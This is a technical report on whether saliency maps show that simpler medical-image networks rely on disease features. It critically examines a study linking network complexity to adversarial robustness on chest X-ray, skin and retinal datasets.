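# Saliency maps as evidence that simpler medical-image networks attend to the disease

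## What is a saliency map, and what counts as a simpler network?

A saliency map is a heat map that scores each part of an input image by its influence on a classifier's output. In medicine the classifier is usually a neural network trained to name a disease from an X-ray, a skin photograph or a retinal scan. The network gives a label without a reason, so a map that highlights a tumour is appealing. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, writes that people usually take a map that highlights the lesion as evidence that the malignancy score is based on the cancer.

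In *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) compared the saliency maps of a small network with those of a large one and concluded that networks of reduced complexity learn the features of disease better. Whether maps can support that conclusion depends on what they measure and what "simpler" means, both of which are less settled than they sound.

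### From pixels to a class score

A digital image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel if the image is grey and three if it is in colour. A convolutional network passes that grid through a series of layers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a layer as sliding a set of small learned filters across its input. Each filter produces a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the input resembles the filter's pattern. The layer then sets negative values to zero (an operation called ReLU) and often keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid. In the network that Zeiler and Fergus studied, the second layer responded to corners and edges, the fourth to things like dog faces, and the fifth to whole objects. The last layers combine the feature maps into one number per class.

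That number is the class score, or logit, and it can take any value. To get probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. If "pneumonia" scores 2 and "normal" scores 0, the probability of pneumonia is e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88.

The difference between score and probability matters for the maps. A class's probability can rise just because another class's score has fallen. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave this as their reason for using scores when they generated images typical of a class, and their saliency maps use the score too. Probabilities also flatten out near 1. If the "normal" score stays at 0 and the pneumonia score drops from 10 to 5, the probability of pneumonia falls only from 0.99995 to 0.993.

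### Four ways to make the map

Below, z(x) is the logit of the class of interest for image x, and p is a position in the image or in a feature map.

Simonyan and colleagues derived the gradient map from a linear classifier, z = w·x + b, where z is the score and the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. Close to any given image, a deep network's score can be approximated by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. The gradient map is therefore M(p) = |∂z/∂x(p)|, using the largest value across the three colour channels if the image has colour. It takes one backward pass to compute. A high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. Because the formula drops the sign, the map does not separate evidence for the disease from evidence against it.

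*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) moved the calculation from the pixels to a late convolutional layer. For each feature map Aₖ in that layer, it averages the derivative of the score over all positions to get a weight, aₖ = mean of ∂z/∂Aₖ(p). It then adds up the feature maps with those weights and sets negative totals to zero: L(p) = max(0, Σₖ aₖAₖ(p)). The resulting map is coarse because a late layer has few positions. In the networks used in the paper, the layer had 14 × 14 positions, so an image 224 pixels wide gets one value for each block of 16 × 16 pixels. In Jaheen's mammograms, one cell of the map spans about 6 mm, far wider than a single calcium speck of the kind that can signal breast cancer.

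*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline image x′, usually black, to the real image x. The score of pixel i is (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂z(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα, where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. A computer approximates the integral, typically in 20 to 300 steps. The pixel scores add up to z(x) − z(x′), the difference between the outputs for the two images, a property called completeness. With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black scores zero however much the network depends on it, which is a problem for chest X-rays, where air looks dark.

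Zeiler and Fergus made occlusion maps, which need no derivatives, by sliding a grey square over the image and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. In terms of the logit z, the score of a patch R is O(R) = z(x) − z(x with R covered). When they covered the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply and the top label became "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. The method is slow because each patch requires another run of the network, and someone has to choose the patch's size and what to fill it with. Jaheen blurred a 12.5-mm window and moved it in 6-mm steps.

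### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has only two pixels and the score is z = min(1, x₁ + x₂), with both pixels equal to 1. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used a small network that behaves this way to illustrate saturation, where a score has reached its maximum. In a medical image, the two pixels could represent two lesions, either of which is enough for the full score.

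The pixels sum to 2, which is above the cap of 1, so a tiny change to either pixel leaves the score at 1 and the gradient map is 0 at both. Covering the first pixel gives min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so the score stays at 1, and covering the second gives the same result. Yet the score depends only on these two pixels, and covering both lowers it from 1 to 0.

Integrated Gradients, here starting from a blank image, raises both pixels together from 0 to 1, so that each equals α and the score is min(1, 2α). The derivative of the score with respect to either pixel is 1 until α reaches 0.5, and 0 after that. Its integral is 0.5, which is multiplied by the pixel's change of 1 to give each pixel a value of 0.5. The two values add up to 1, as completeness requires.

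| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0 | 0 | Would a tiny change to this pixel move the score? |
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | 0 | 0 | Would the score fall if this pixel alone were missing? |
| Integrated Gradients, blank baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | What share of the rise from the blank image belongs to this pixel? |
| Occlusion of both pixels together | 1 for the pair | 1 for the pair | Would the score fall if both were missing? |

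Grad-CAM would also give zero here if we treated the two pixels as a feature map, because its weight is an average of derivatives that are all zero. These results are all correct, but the methods measure different things, and a map can be blank over a lesion that the network uses.

Methods that account for the full difference in score can still divide it differently among pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a score of min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and pixel values of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients assigns the entire score to the first pixel. A method from the economics of cost-sharing, which averages over every order of switching the pixels on, assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one method to the other is somewhat subjective.

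### Signs of disease, shortcuts and what a network relies on

A disease-relevant feature is an image feature that a clinician would accept as a sign of the disease. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of small red dots in a photograph of the retina. The dots indicate microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, which are a sign of diabetic retinopathy.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. The chest drain is a standard example. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so X-rays labeled "collapsed lung" often show one. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) explains that treatment devices become correlated with the disease label, and a network can learn the device instead of the disease. Such a network would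 fail on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

Some shortcuts, such as drains, appear in a specific part of the image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists drains, surgical skin markings and the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray, as well as the hospital or scanner that produced the image. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) adds differences in image resolution. Cues from the hospital, scanner or resolution can be spread over the whole image, and a heat map is poorly suited to showing them.

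A network relies on a feature, whether the disease or a shortcut, to the extent that its output depends on that feature. Researchers measure reliance by changing the feature, which does not require a saliency map. Jaheen fills the lesion in from the surrounding tissue, records how far the malignancy score drops, and subtracts the average drop from filling in same-shaped regions elsewhere in the breast. The subtraction is needed because an edited image may look unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score can fall for this reason alone. Finding information about a cue in a network's internal layers is not enough to show that the network relies on it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes encoding a cue from relying on it, and recommends testing for reliance by changing the cue while keeping the clinical content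 the same.

Localisation is how closely a saliency map agrees with a region that an expert has marked. Researchers can compute it without testing what the network does when the lesion is gone. Faithfulness is how well a map marks the pixels the network relies on. To estimate it, researchers remove the pixels that the map scores highest, without using the expert's outline, and check whether the output changes more than when they remove other pixels.

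A map can be faithful without localising the disease well, and vice versa. If a network relies on a chest drain, a faithful map will highlight the drain and so localise the disease badly. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) reports a change in training that moved maps towards brain tumours without consistently making them more faithful.

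### What makes one network simpler than another

The easiest measure of a network's complexity is depth, the number of layers. Another is the parameter count, the number of values the network adjusts during training. The two often rise together. CBR-LargeT, a plain convolutional network that Raghu and colleagues designed, has five layers and 8.5 million parameters. The ResNet-50 they compared it with is more complex on both measures, with 50 layers and 23.6 million parameters. A ResNet is a network with extra connections that let signals bypass some of its layers.

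That ordering does not hold for ResNets in general, because the name specifies a network's depth but not its width. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced the design and included thin versions for small images, with 0.27 million parameters at 20 layers and 0.46 million at 32. A thin 50-layer ResNet in *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (2017) has about 756,000 parameters. CBR-LargeT has eleven times as many as that 50-layer network, though it has only five layers. It uses large 7 × 7 filters, and their number doubles at each layer from 32 to 512, so the last convolutional layer alone has 7 × 7 × 256 × 512 weights, or about 6.4 million. Rodriguez and colleagues varied complexity by changing the number of layers and residual blocks and gave no parameter counts, so "simpler" in their study means shallower.

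A third measure is the complexity of the learned function, or how intricately the output varies as the image changes. People probably have this in mind when they expect a simple network to behave sensibly, but it is the hardest measure to define precisely. A network's size does not determine it. For example, the two-pixel score min(1, x₁ + x₂) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), which takes a single hidden unit. A network with a thousand copies of that unit, each weighted by a thousandth, has about a thousand times the parameters but computes the same function. The two networks also have the same gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion maps, because all three depend only on how the output responds to the input. Their Grad-CAM maps may differ because Grad-CAM uses an internal layer.

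Some evidence suggests that real medical networks have more parameters than they need. Raghu and colleagues found in 2019 that the lowest layer of ResNet-50 changed much less during training than the same layer in smaller networks, even when training started from random weights, which they took as a sign that the network was larger than the task required. Rodriguez and colleagues tried to see the learned function more directly by drawing the boundary between classes in two dimensions, though they acknowledge that this projection loses information.

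### Three things called generalising

In the weakest sense, a network generalises if it is accurate on held-out data, which are images from the same source that its developers kept out of training. Small and large networks rarely differ much on this test. On retinal photographs, Raghu and colleagues reported an AUC of 96.2% for CBR-LargeT, the smaller network, and 96.4% for ResNet-50, both trained from random weights. (AUC is the chance that a network scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one.) Held-out data also tend to contain the same shortcuts as the training data, so a network that relies on a shortcut such as a chest drain can pass the test easily.

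External generalisation is accuracy on data from hospitals or devices absent from the training data. A shortcut that depends on local habits or equipment may fail on such data, so this sense of generalisation is closest to what a hospital buying a system wants to know.

Adversarial robustness is accuracy on images altered by tiny changes chosen to cause errors. An attacker can compute those changes from the derivative of the network's error with respect to each pixel, which is closely related to the gradient map. The changes are too small for a person to notice, and no scanner would produce them by accident. Rodriguez and colleagues measured this kind of robustness, which is separate from performance at another hospital. In 2021, *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* reported on chest X-ray networks trained to resist such attacks,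 and it included a separate test on 22,433 X-rays from a different institution to find out whether the networks worked there.

### From the map to the forecast

This report examines the inference that a network whose saliency map falls on the lesion uses the lesion and will therefore generalise.

A saliency map that highlights a lesion shows that the network relies on the lesion only if the map is faithful and the lesion is more than a minor cue among several. Comparing two networks also requires the mapping method to be about equally faithful for both. Otherwise, a tidier map may reflect the method rather than the network. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they found it hard to tell a network's errors from those of the mapping method.

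Inferring that a network generalises because it uses the lesion is more plausible for some senses of "generalise" than for others. A lesion indicates disease in every hospital, whereas drains and scanners vary, so relying on the lesion should help a network generalise to other hospitals. But a new scanner or stain can change how the lesion looks. An attacker can alter the lesion's pixels too, so it is much less clear that relying on the lesion protects against adversarial changes.

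In *A Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning Models for Automated Cross-Preparation Diagnosis*, Karasu Benyes, Welch and colleagues (2022) trained networks to grade Pap smears, the cell samples that doctors use to screen for cervical cancer. Their saliency maps highlighted abnormal cells, so they reasoned that the model could "be assumed to be more generalizable". They did not say which of their eight models they had mapped.

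They then tested the networks on slides from a different preparation method. The two smallest networks, with about 61,000 and 31,000 parameters, had graded held-out images into four classes with 93.9% and 96.5% accuracy. On the new slides, their accuracy was 60% and 59%, the lowest in the group, even though there were only two classes to tell apart. ResNet-101, with 43 million parameters, reached 88%. But ResNet-101 also started from weights learned on everyday photographs, and the small networks did not, so the result cannot be attributed to small size alone.

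## What did the study claiming that simpler networks look at the disease find?

Researchers often classify medical images with large networks designed for everyday photographs. Rodriguez and colleagues asked whether the size of these networks makes them easier to attack. They trained five networks on three kinds of medical image, and the shallowest resisted attack far better than the others on all three. They then used saliency maps to explain the difference, but this explanation is much less well supported than the difference itself, and several of the study's own results count against it.

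### Why a small network might be enough

The idea that standard networks are too big for medicine comes largely from Raghu and colleagues. In 2019 they designed a family of plain networks, including CBR-LargeT, that were between a third and a twentieth of the usual size. They first tested these networks on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. The correct class was among the top five predictions 92% of the time for ResNet-50, a standard network, and 77.5% of the time for CBR-LargeT.

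The gap mostly disappeared on medical images. When both networks were trained from random weights on chest X-rays, CBR-LargeT had an AUC of 81.5% for partial lung collapse and ResNet-50 had 79.5%. For fluid around the lungs, the figures were 88.4% and 88.7%. When Raghu and colleagues cut the training set to 5,000 retinal photographs, CBR-LargeT scored higher, with 93.6% against 92.2%. They suggested that standard networks have many of their parameters in the upper layers to separate 1,000 classes, while a medical task may have only five. These results are about accuracy and don't show how either network responds to an attack.

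Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) studied attacks in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* and found that it took smaller changes to fool medical networks than to fool networks for everyday photographs. They gave two reasons. The first was that biological textures create more regions where the gradient is high. The second was that standard networks have more parameters than the medical task needs, which Ma and colleagues said produces a "sharp loss landscape", where the loss (a measure of how wrong the network's output is) climbs steeply after a small change. Rodriguez and colleagues treated the second reason as an untested hypothesis, because Ma and colleagues had compared medical with everyday images, not small networks with large ones.

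Ma and colleagues also reported that attacks disturb wide areas outside the lesion. The usual attacks alter nearly every pixel by design, so this is to be expected whatever the network relies on. The finding therefore gives little support to the idea that a network relying only on the lesion would be harder to attack.

Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto had found in 2021 that a network's design made little difference to its robustness when the attacker adds one fixed pattern to every image. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this contrary finding but reply that all the networks in that comparison were large.

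### Five networks and two attacks

The chest X-ray dataset had 5,863 images labelled "pneumonia" or "normal". The skin dataset had about 17,800 dermoscopy images, which are magnified photographs of skin lesions, labelled "melanoma" or "not melanoma". The retinal dataset had 84,495 optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use light to picture a cross-section of the retina, labelled as normal or as one of three retinal diseases.

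On each dataset, Rodriguez and colleagues trained CBR-LargeT and ResNets with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers, all from random weights. They did this ten times, each time with a new random split into training and test images, for a total of 50 networks per dataset. They then used full access to the network to attack about 150 test images from each class.

The simpler of the study's two attacks was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes x′ = x − ε · sign(∂L/∂x). L is the loss for the attacker's target class, which in this study was the class the network gave the lowest probability. Every pixel with a non-zero derivative moves by ε in whichever direction makes the target class more likely. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point and takes 20 smaller steps of 0.1ε, recalculating the derivatives at each step and pulling back any pixel that moves more than ε from its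 original value. PGD is usually the stronger attack.

Rodriguez and colleagues scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1 but used values of ε up to 10, so ε is presumably in units of 1/255. An ε of 1 would then change each pixel by at most one grey level in an ordinary digital image. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Chest X-ray, no attack | Chest X-ray, FGSM (ε = 1) | Chest X-ray, PGD (ε = 1) | Skin, no attack | Skin, FGSM (ε = 0.1) | Skin, PGD (ε = 0.1) | OCT, no attack | OCT, FGSM (ε = 2) | OCT, PGD (ε = 2) |
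|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBR-LargeT | 96.43 | 88.83 | 88.37 | 96.40 | 92.80 | 92.63 | 96.30 | 88.58 | 78.35 |
| ResNet-8 | 97.43 | 24.63 | 15.07 | 95.53 | 66.30 | 53.30 | 95.53 | 63.85 | 55.85 |
| ResNet-20 | 97.46 | 15.13 | 7.10 | 95.03 | 49.37 | 38.17 | 95.03 | 63.00 | 35.23 |
| ResNet-32 | 97.41 | 5.77 | 0.43 | 95.07 | 53.23 | 41.83 | 95.07 | 67.88 | 37.98 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.90 | 9.37 | 0.83 | 95.20 | 49.10 | 43.63 | 95.20 | 68.65 | 36.13 |

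On unaltered chest X-rays, CBR-LargeT and ResNet-50 were both about 97% accurate. Under the PGD attack, CBR-LargeT was 88.37% accurate and ResNet-50 0.83%. For each dataset, Rodriguez and colleagues chose the attack strength, ε, that gave the widest gap between the most and least robust networks, so the gap is narrower for weaker or stronger attacks. But CBR-LargeT led on every dataset under both attacks, usually by far more than its accuracy varied between training runs.

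The table appears to contain a mistake. Each of the four ResNets has the same average accuracy, to two decimal places, on unaltered skin images as on unaltered OCT scans. The standard deviations differ, so the most likely explanation is that someone copied the averages from one dataset to the other. The same figures appear in the first author's doctoral dissertation, Rodriguez (2023), *Toward Security and Privacy Enhanced Deep Neural Networks*. The accuracies under attack differ between the datasets, so the main result still holds. But the comparison is meant to be between networks that start out equally accurate, and the apparent mistake puts that in doubt for one of the two datasets.

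### From the maps to the features

Because the networks were about equally accurate on unaltered images, Rodriguez and colleagues looked for a difference in which features the networks relied on. They used a distinction between robust and non-robust features from earlier research on adversarial attacks. A robust feature is strongly correlated with the label, and only a large change to the image can reverse that correlation. A non-robust feature is only weakly correlated with the label. Using it still gives the network some accuracy, but a tiny change to the image can reverse the correlation.

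Suppose CBR-LargeT relies mainly on lesions, such as the white patches in the lung that signal pneumonia, while ResNet-50 relies on many faint cues scattered over the image. Both could be accurate on ordinary images. An attack that makes tiny changes to the image would reverse the faint cues but leave the patches intact, so only ResNet-50's accuracy would collapse. CBR-LargeT's saliency maps would concentrate on the lesions and hardly change during the attack, while ResNet-50's would be spread out.

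That is roughly what Rodriguez and colleagues reported. They described the small network's maps as concentrated on the regions of interest, and ResNet-50's as "more sporadic", with attention to areas that do not help identify the disease. One hypothesis would therefore explain the accuracies and the position and stability of the maps. It also fits the earlier suggestion that standard networks have more parameters than medical tasks require. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the maps "reveal" that less complex networks learn the features of disease better.

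Rodriguez's dissertation discusses the maps more cautiously. Rodriguez writes that the scattered maps "may indicate" that the larger networks have learned the wrong textures, suggests that these networks may be too complex to learn the right ones, and calls for further investigation.

### The maps do not follow the robustness results

Rodriguez and colleagues judged the maps by eye. They did not compare them with lesions outlined by an expert or score how concentrated the maps were. They also did not report how many images they examined or which of the ten trained copies of each network produced the maps. The accuracy results come from ten runs on hundreds of images, so the study gives much more evidence about accuracy than about where the networks look.

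The dissertation's figure of medical maps shows one image per network and dataset, and its chest X-ray maps for ResNet-50 and CBR-LargeT are for different classes. Rodriguez and colleagues drew each map for the class the network had predicted. CBR-LargeT correctly labelled its X-ray "pneumonia", but ResNet-50 labelled an X-ray of a patient with pneumonia "normal" before any attack, with 90.1% confidence. The maps could differ for that reason alone if they came from class scores, but not if they came from probabilities, because in a two-class network one probability rises by exactly as much as the other falls. Rodriguez and colleagues do not say which they used. The attack then changed ResNet-50's answer to the correct one, "pneumonia".

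The OCT example raises a different problem. Both networks correctly identified swelling of the retina in the unaltered scan, and the attack made both classify it as normal with 100% confidence. In the published paper, Rodriguez and colleagues say that CBR-LargeT's maps barely changed under attack on any of the three datasets. If they used the same scan in that paper, the network's map barely changed even though its diagnosis reversed.

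They also interpret stability differently for the two networks. They take the stability of CBR-LargeT's maps under attack as the desired behaviour of a network that relies on robust features. Some of ResNet-50's maps also hardly changed, which they explain by arguing that a small change to a non-robust feature can alter the output a great deal, so the map need not change. Either reading is possible on its own, but if a stable map is compatible with both kinds of feature, it is not evidence of which kind a network relies on.

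There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the location of a map's high values explains resistance to these attacks. Let d be the score for the correct class minus the score for the wrong one, so that the network errs when d falls below zero. For a very small ε, an FGSM-style attack can lower d by about ε × Σₚ|∂d/∂x(p)|, that is, ε times the sum of a gradient map for d. The sum does not depend on where the high values are. A map with 100 pixels at 1 and the rest at 0 has a sum of 100. A map with 50,000 pixels at 0.001 has a sum of 50, so the network with the scattered map would be harder to attack. Concentration helps only if it lowers the total. Rodriguez and colleagues did not report totals, and a heat map does not show them if its colours run from its own lowest value to its own highest.

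#### What happened after adversarial training

Rodriguez and colleagues also trained the four ResNets on attacked images, a method known as adversarial training. This gives the best available check on their explanation, because it produced new maps and new accuracies. They started from the weights of the ordinary networks and generated new PGD attacks during training. For this experiment, they did not report results for CBR-LargeT or variation between runs. The accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

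| Network | Chest X-ray, no attack | Chest X-ray, PGD (ε = 10) | Skin, no attack | Skin, PGD (ε = 1) | OCT, no attack | OCT, PGD (ε = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 94.01 | 82.14 | 88.14 | 82.37 | 78.12 | 47.28 |
| ResNet-20 | 88.27 | 74.05 | 89.56 | 74.49 | 71.01 | 62.56 |
| ResNet-32 | 84.92 | 72.96 | 88.02 | 80.01 | 62.77 | 57.06 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.90 | 61.11 | 89.64 | 74.92 | 88.67 | 67.95 |

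This time, Rodriguez and colleagues described ResNet-50's maps as more concentrated on the regions of interest and ResNet-8's as more sporadic. They had used almost the same words before, but with the smaller network's maps as the more concentrated ones. If concentrated maps are a sign of robust features, ResNet-50 should have been more robust than ResNet-8. It was more robust on OCT scans (67.95% against 47.28%), but ResNet-8 was more robust on chest X-rays (82.14% against 61.11%) and skin images (82.37% against 74.92%).

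ResNet-8 was also more accurate on unaltered chest X-rays, which may have given it an advantage under attack. That cannot explain the result on the skin images, where ResNet-50 was slightly more accurate before the attack and less accurate after it. Judging robustness by the maps would therefore pick the wrong network on two of the three datasets. Adversarial training may itself change how the maps look, which would be another reason not to infer robustness from their appearance.

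Rodriguez and colleagues proposed a different rule for these networks. It predicts that the most robust network will probably be the one with the highest accuracy on unaltered images or, if all are similarly accurate, the least complex one. The rule correctly predicts the most robust network on each dataset, but it does poorly at ranking the others. On chest X-rays, ResNet-50 had the second-highest accuracy without an attack and the lowest with one. The same was true of ResNet-8 on OCT scans.

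The training method also mattered much more than depth. An ordinary ResNet-50 got less than 1% of chest X-rays right at ε = 1. After adversarial training, it got 61% right at ε = 10, where the changes were ten times as large, but its accuracy on unaltered X-rays fell from 96.90% to 89.90%.

#### The same gap without the scattered maps

In his dissertation, Rodriguez repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs in ten classes. He replaced CBR-LargeT with a plain six-layer network and also made two-class and four-class versions of CIFAR-10 to match the medical datasets. On the two-class version, the plain network and ResNet-50 had similar accuracies without an attack, 99.17% and 98.53%. Under the PGD attack, they fell to 87.30% and 52.90%.

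The small network was again much more robust on everyday photographs, by 34 percentage points. But Rodriguez found that the two networks' maps highlighted similar regions on unaltered photographs, without the scattered pattern he had noticed in ResNet-50's medical maps. He suggested that this might be because everyday photographs lack biological texture. Texture might explain why the maps differ between the two kinds of image, but a difference in the maps can't account for the robustness gap on photographs, where the maps were similar. If something else makes the small network robust on photographs, it might do the same on X-rays.

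### Is the shallow network really the simpler one?

Rodriguez and colleagues report that more complex networks are less robust, but in their medical results most of that relationship comes from a single network, CBR-LargeT. Under PGD attacks, accuracy falls from CBR-LargeT to ResNet-8 by 73 points on chest X-rays, 39 on skin images and 23 on OCT scans, although the two networks differ by only three layers. From ResNet-8 to ResNet-50, a difference of 42 layers, accuracy falls by 14, 10 and 20 points.

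The three deepest networks do not rank consistently by robustness. On skin images, accuracy under PGD rises slightly from ResNet-20 to ResNet-32 to ResNet-50, but the differences are well within the variation between runs. On OCT scans under FGSM, ResNet-50 is the most robust of the four ResNets. ResNet-8 is more robust than the deeper ResNets under PGD on all three datasets, so depth may have some effect, but the larger gap is between two families of network.

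The experiments in Rodriguez's dissertation give mixed evidence on how depth affects robustness. On the two-class photographs, accuracy under PGD fell steadily from 71.13% for ResNet-8 to 52.90% for ResNet-50, and it also fell steadily on the ten-class version. Results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, did not follow this pattern. With all ten digits, ResNet-50 was the most robust, at 97.39%, and ResNet-8 was the least, at 89.77%.

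CBR-LargeT differs from the ResNets in several ways besides depth. It lacks their bypass connections, uses large filters, and shrinks the feature maps after every layer. As a result, each value in its last convolutional layer depends on a patch of 217 × 217 pixels, nearly an entire 224 × 224 image. Any of these differences could affect robustness, and the experiment does not test them separately.

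#### The missing parameter counts

CBR-LargeT, with its 8.5 million parameters, may not have been smaller than the ResNets. Neither the paper nor the dissertation gives parameter counts for the ResNets, which could be full-sized ImageNet networks or the thin kind for small images. There are some signs that Rodriguez and colleagues used the latter.

The dissertation cites the Keras software library as the source of the ResNet design. A Keras example script, *Trains a ResNet on the CIFAR10 dataset*, builds thin ResNets whose depth must equal 6n + 2 for some whole number n. The study's four depths fit this rule, with n equal to 1, 3, 5 and 8. The script's training recipe also resembles the dissertation's, with the Adam optimiser, batches of 32 images, two mechanisms for lowering the learning rate, and a saved copy of the network that does best on validation images.

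However, the dissertation describes Rodriguez starting with a standard ImageNet design and gradually removing layers. The depths are compatible with that too. The ImageNet version of ResNet-50 has 16 blocks of three layers plus two more layers, so networks with 2, 6 and 10 such blocks would have 8, 20 and 32 layers. The training recipe is too common to help much in identifying the design. The thin design is therefore only a plausible inference.

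What the study can claim depends on whether its ResNets were thin or full-sized. If they were thin, CBR-LargeT had about 30 times as many parameters as ResNet-20 and about 100 times as many as ResNet-8, which would have roughly 0.08 million. The most robust network would then have been the largest of the five, and following the advice to choose the smallest adequate network would mean choosing a different one. If the ResNets were full-sized, CBR-LargeT had about a third as many parameters as ResNet-50, but we still wouldn't know whether it was larger or smaller than ResNet-8.

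The thin design would also make ResNet-8 a strange comparison with CBR-LargeT because the two would use very different amounts of context. Each value in ResNet-8's last convolutional layer would depend on a patch of only 25 × 25 pixels.

### Other explanations for the gap

Rodriguez himself raises an alternative explanation, that a larger network might give the attacker a larger space to search, so that PGD finds a more damaging change. The small network would then look robust partly because the attack on it was weaker. He proposes a simple test of whether altered images that fool the large network also fool the small one, but he does not report having done it.

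PGD should normally lower accuracy more than FGSM because it refines its changes over 20 steps. Yet on the ten-class photographs, the plain six-layer network scored 84.03% under PGD and 76.43% under FGSM, and ResNet-8 shows the same reversal. At least in that experiment, PGD was not finding the worst change available. In the medical results, PGD accuracy is lower than FGSM accuracy in every case, but that alone does not prove that the attack was equally strong against both families of network.

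Rodriguez and colleagues also used plots to support their explanation. They took the output of each network's last layer for every image, including the attacked ones, and used a method called t-SNE to place similar images close together on a flat plot. A separate classifier then coloured the plot by giving each point the label of its nearest neighbours. ResNet-50's plot had a more complicated boundary between the classes and more images close to it, which Rodriguez and colleagues took to mean that a small change would move an image across the boundary.

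The boundary in such a plot belongs to the second classifier, and t-SNE does not preserve distances reliably, so closeness to the boundary is weak evidence about the network itself. The plots also fit the results poorly. The robustness gap was largest on chest X-rays, but the dissertation reports that the attacked X-rays moved very little for either network. Adversarial training made the networks much more robust, yet Rodriguez and colleagues say it generally made the boundaries more complicated.

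### Tiny changes and new hospitals

From these results, Rodriguez and colleagues recommend that medical users who lack the expertise to defend against attacks choose the least complex network that is accurate enough. The study gives some support for choosing CBR-LargeT over a ResNet trained from random weights. Many medical ResNets start from ImageNet weights, but Rodriguez and colleagues did not test those because Raghu and colleagues had found little benefit from such weights on large datasets. With 5,000 retinal photographs, about the number of images in the chest X-ray dataset, ImageNet weights raised ResNet-50's AUC from 92.2% to 94.6%.

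It is still unclear whether the advice holds for other designs. The 2025 review and benchmark study *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* found no systematic comparison of network designs under a single strong set of attacks on a realistic medical task. It describes whether some designs are inherently safer as an open question.

The study also did not test external generalisation. Rodriguez and colleagues split each dataset at random, so the test images came from the same sources as the training images. The dissertation mentions that Rodriguez augmented the melanoma images, which normally means adding altered copies. If he did so before splitting the data, versions of the same lesion could have ended up in both the training and test sets.

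Resistance to tiny changes would be a poor guide to performance at another hospital even if the map argument were sound. Rodriguez and colleagues define a robust feature as one strongly correlated with the label, and a shortcut can meet that definition as well as a lesion can. Changing each pixel by one grey level will not hide a chest drain, so a network that relied on the drain could do very well in this kind of test.

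## Do saliency maps depend on what the network has learned?

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned about a disease, erasing that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests, and some popular methods failed them. Critics have since argued that a method can fail for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Later work on chest X-rays found that the same network, trained twice on the same images, often produces two quite different maps, which matters more for a comparison such as CBR-LargeT against ResNet-50.

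### Erasing the learning

The weight test begins with a trained network, one image and its map. The researcher replaces the learned weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers and makes a new map for the same image. They then randomise the next layer down as well, and so on until no learned weights remain. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 steps with Inception v3, a large network for everyday photographs, and also tested small networks trained on pictures of digits and clothes. In a variant, they randomised only one layer at a time to find out which layers a map depends on.

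The label test compares the maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. The researcher trains the second network until it matches the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. Because the labels no longer have anything to do with the images' content, the network can only do this by memorising them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. Adebayo and colleagues point out that if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the maps stayed the same, the maps could not have explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

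Both tests need a measure of how much a map has changed. Rank correlation ranks each map's pixels by score and compares the two orders, giving 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. Adebayo and colleagues calculated it with and without the signs of the scores. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and gives 1 for identical maps.

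### Which methods passed

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights did, so Adebayo and colleagues judged that both methods passed. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed however many layers they randomised. It computes a gradient map but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, failed too.

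In one of their examples, they took a network trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the bones and made a Guided Backpropagation map. Then they randomised all of the network's weights and made another. The two maps were "virtually indistinguishable", so a doctor shown either one could not have told whether it came from the trained network.

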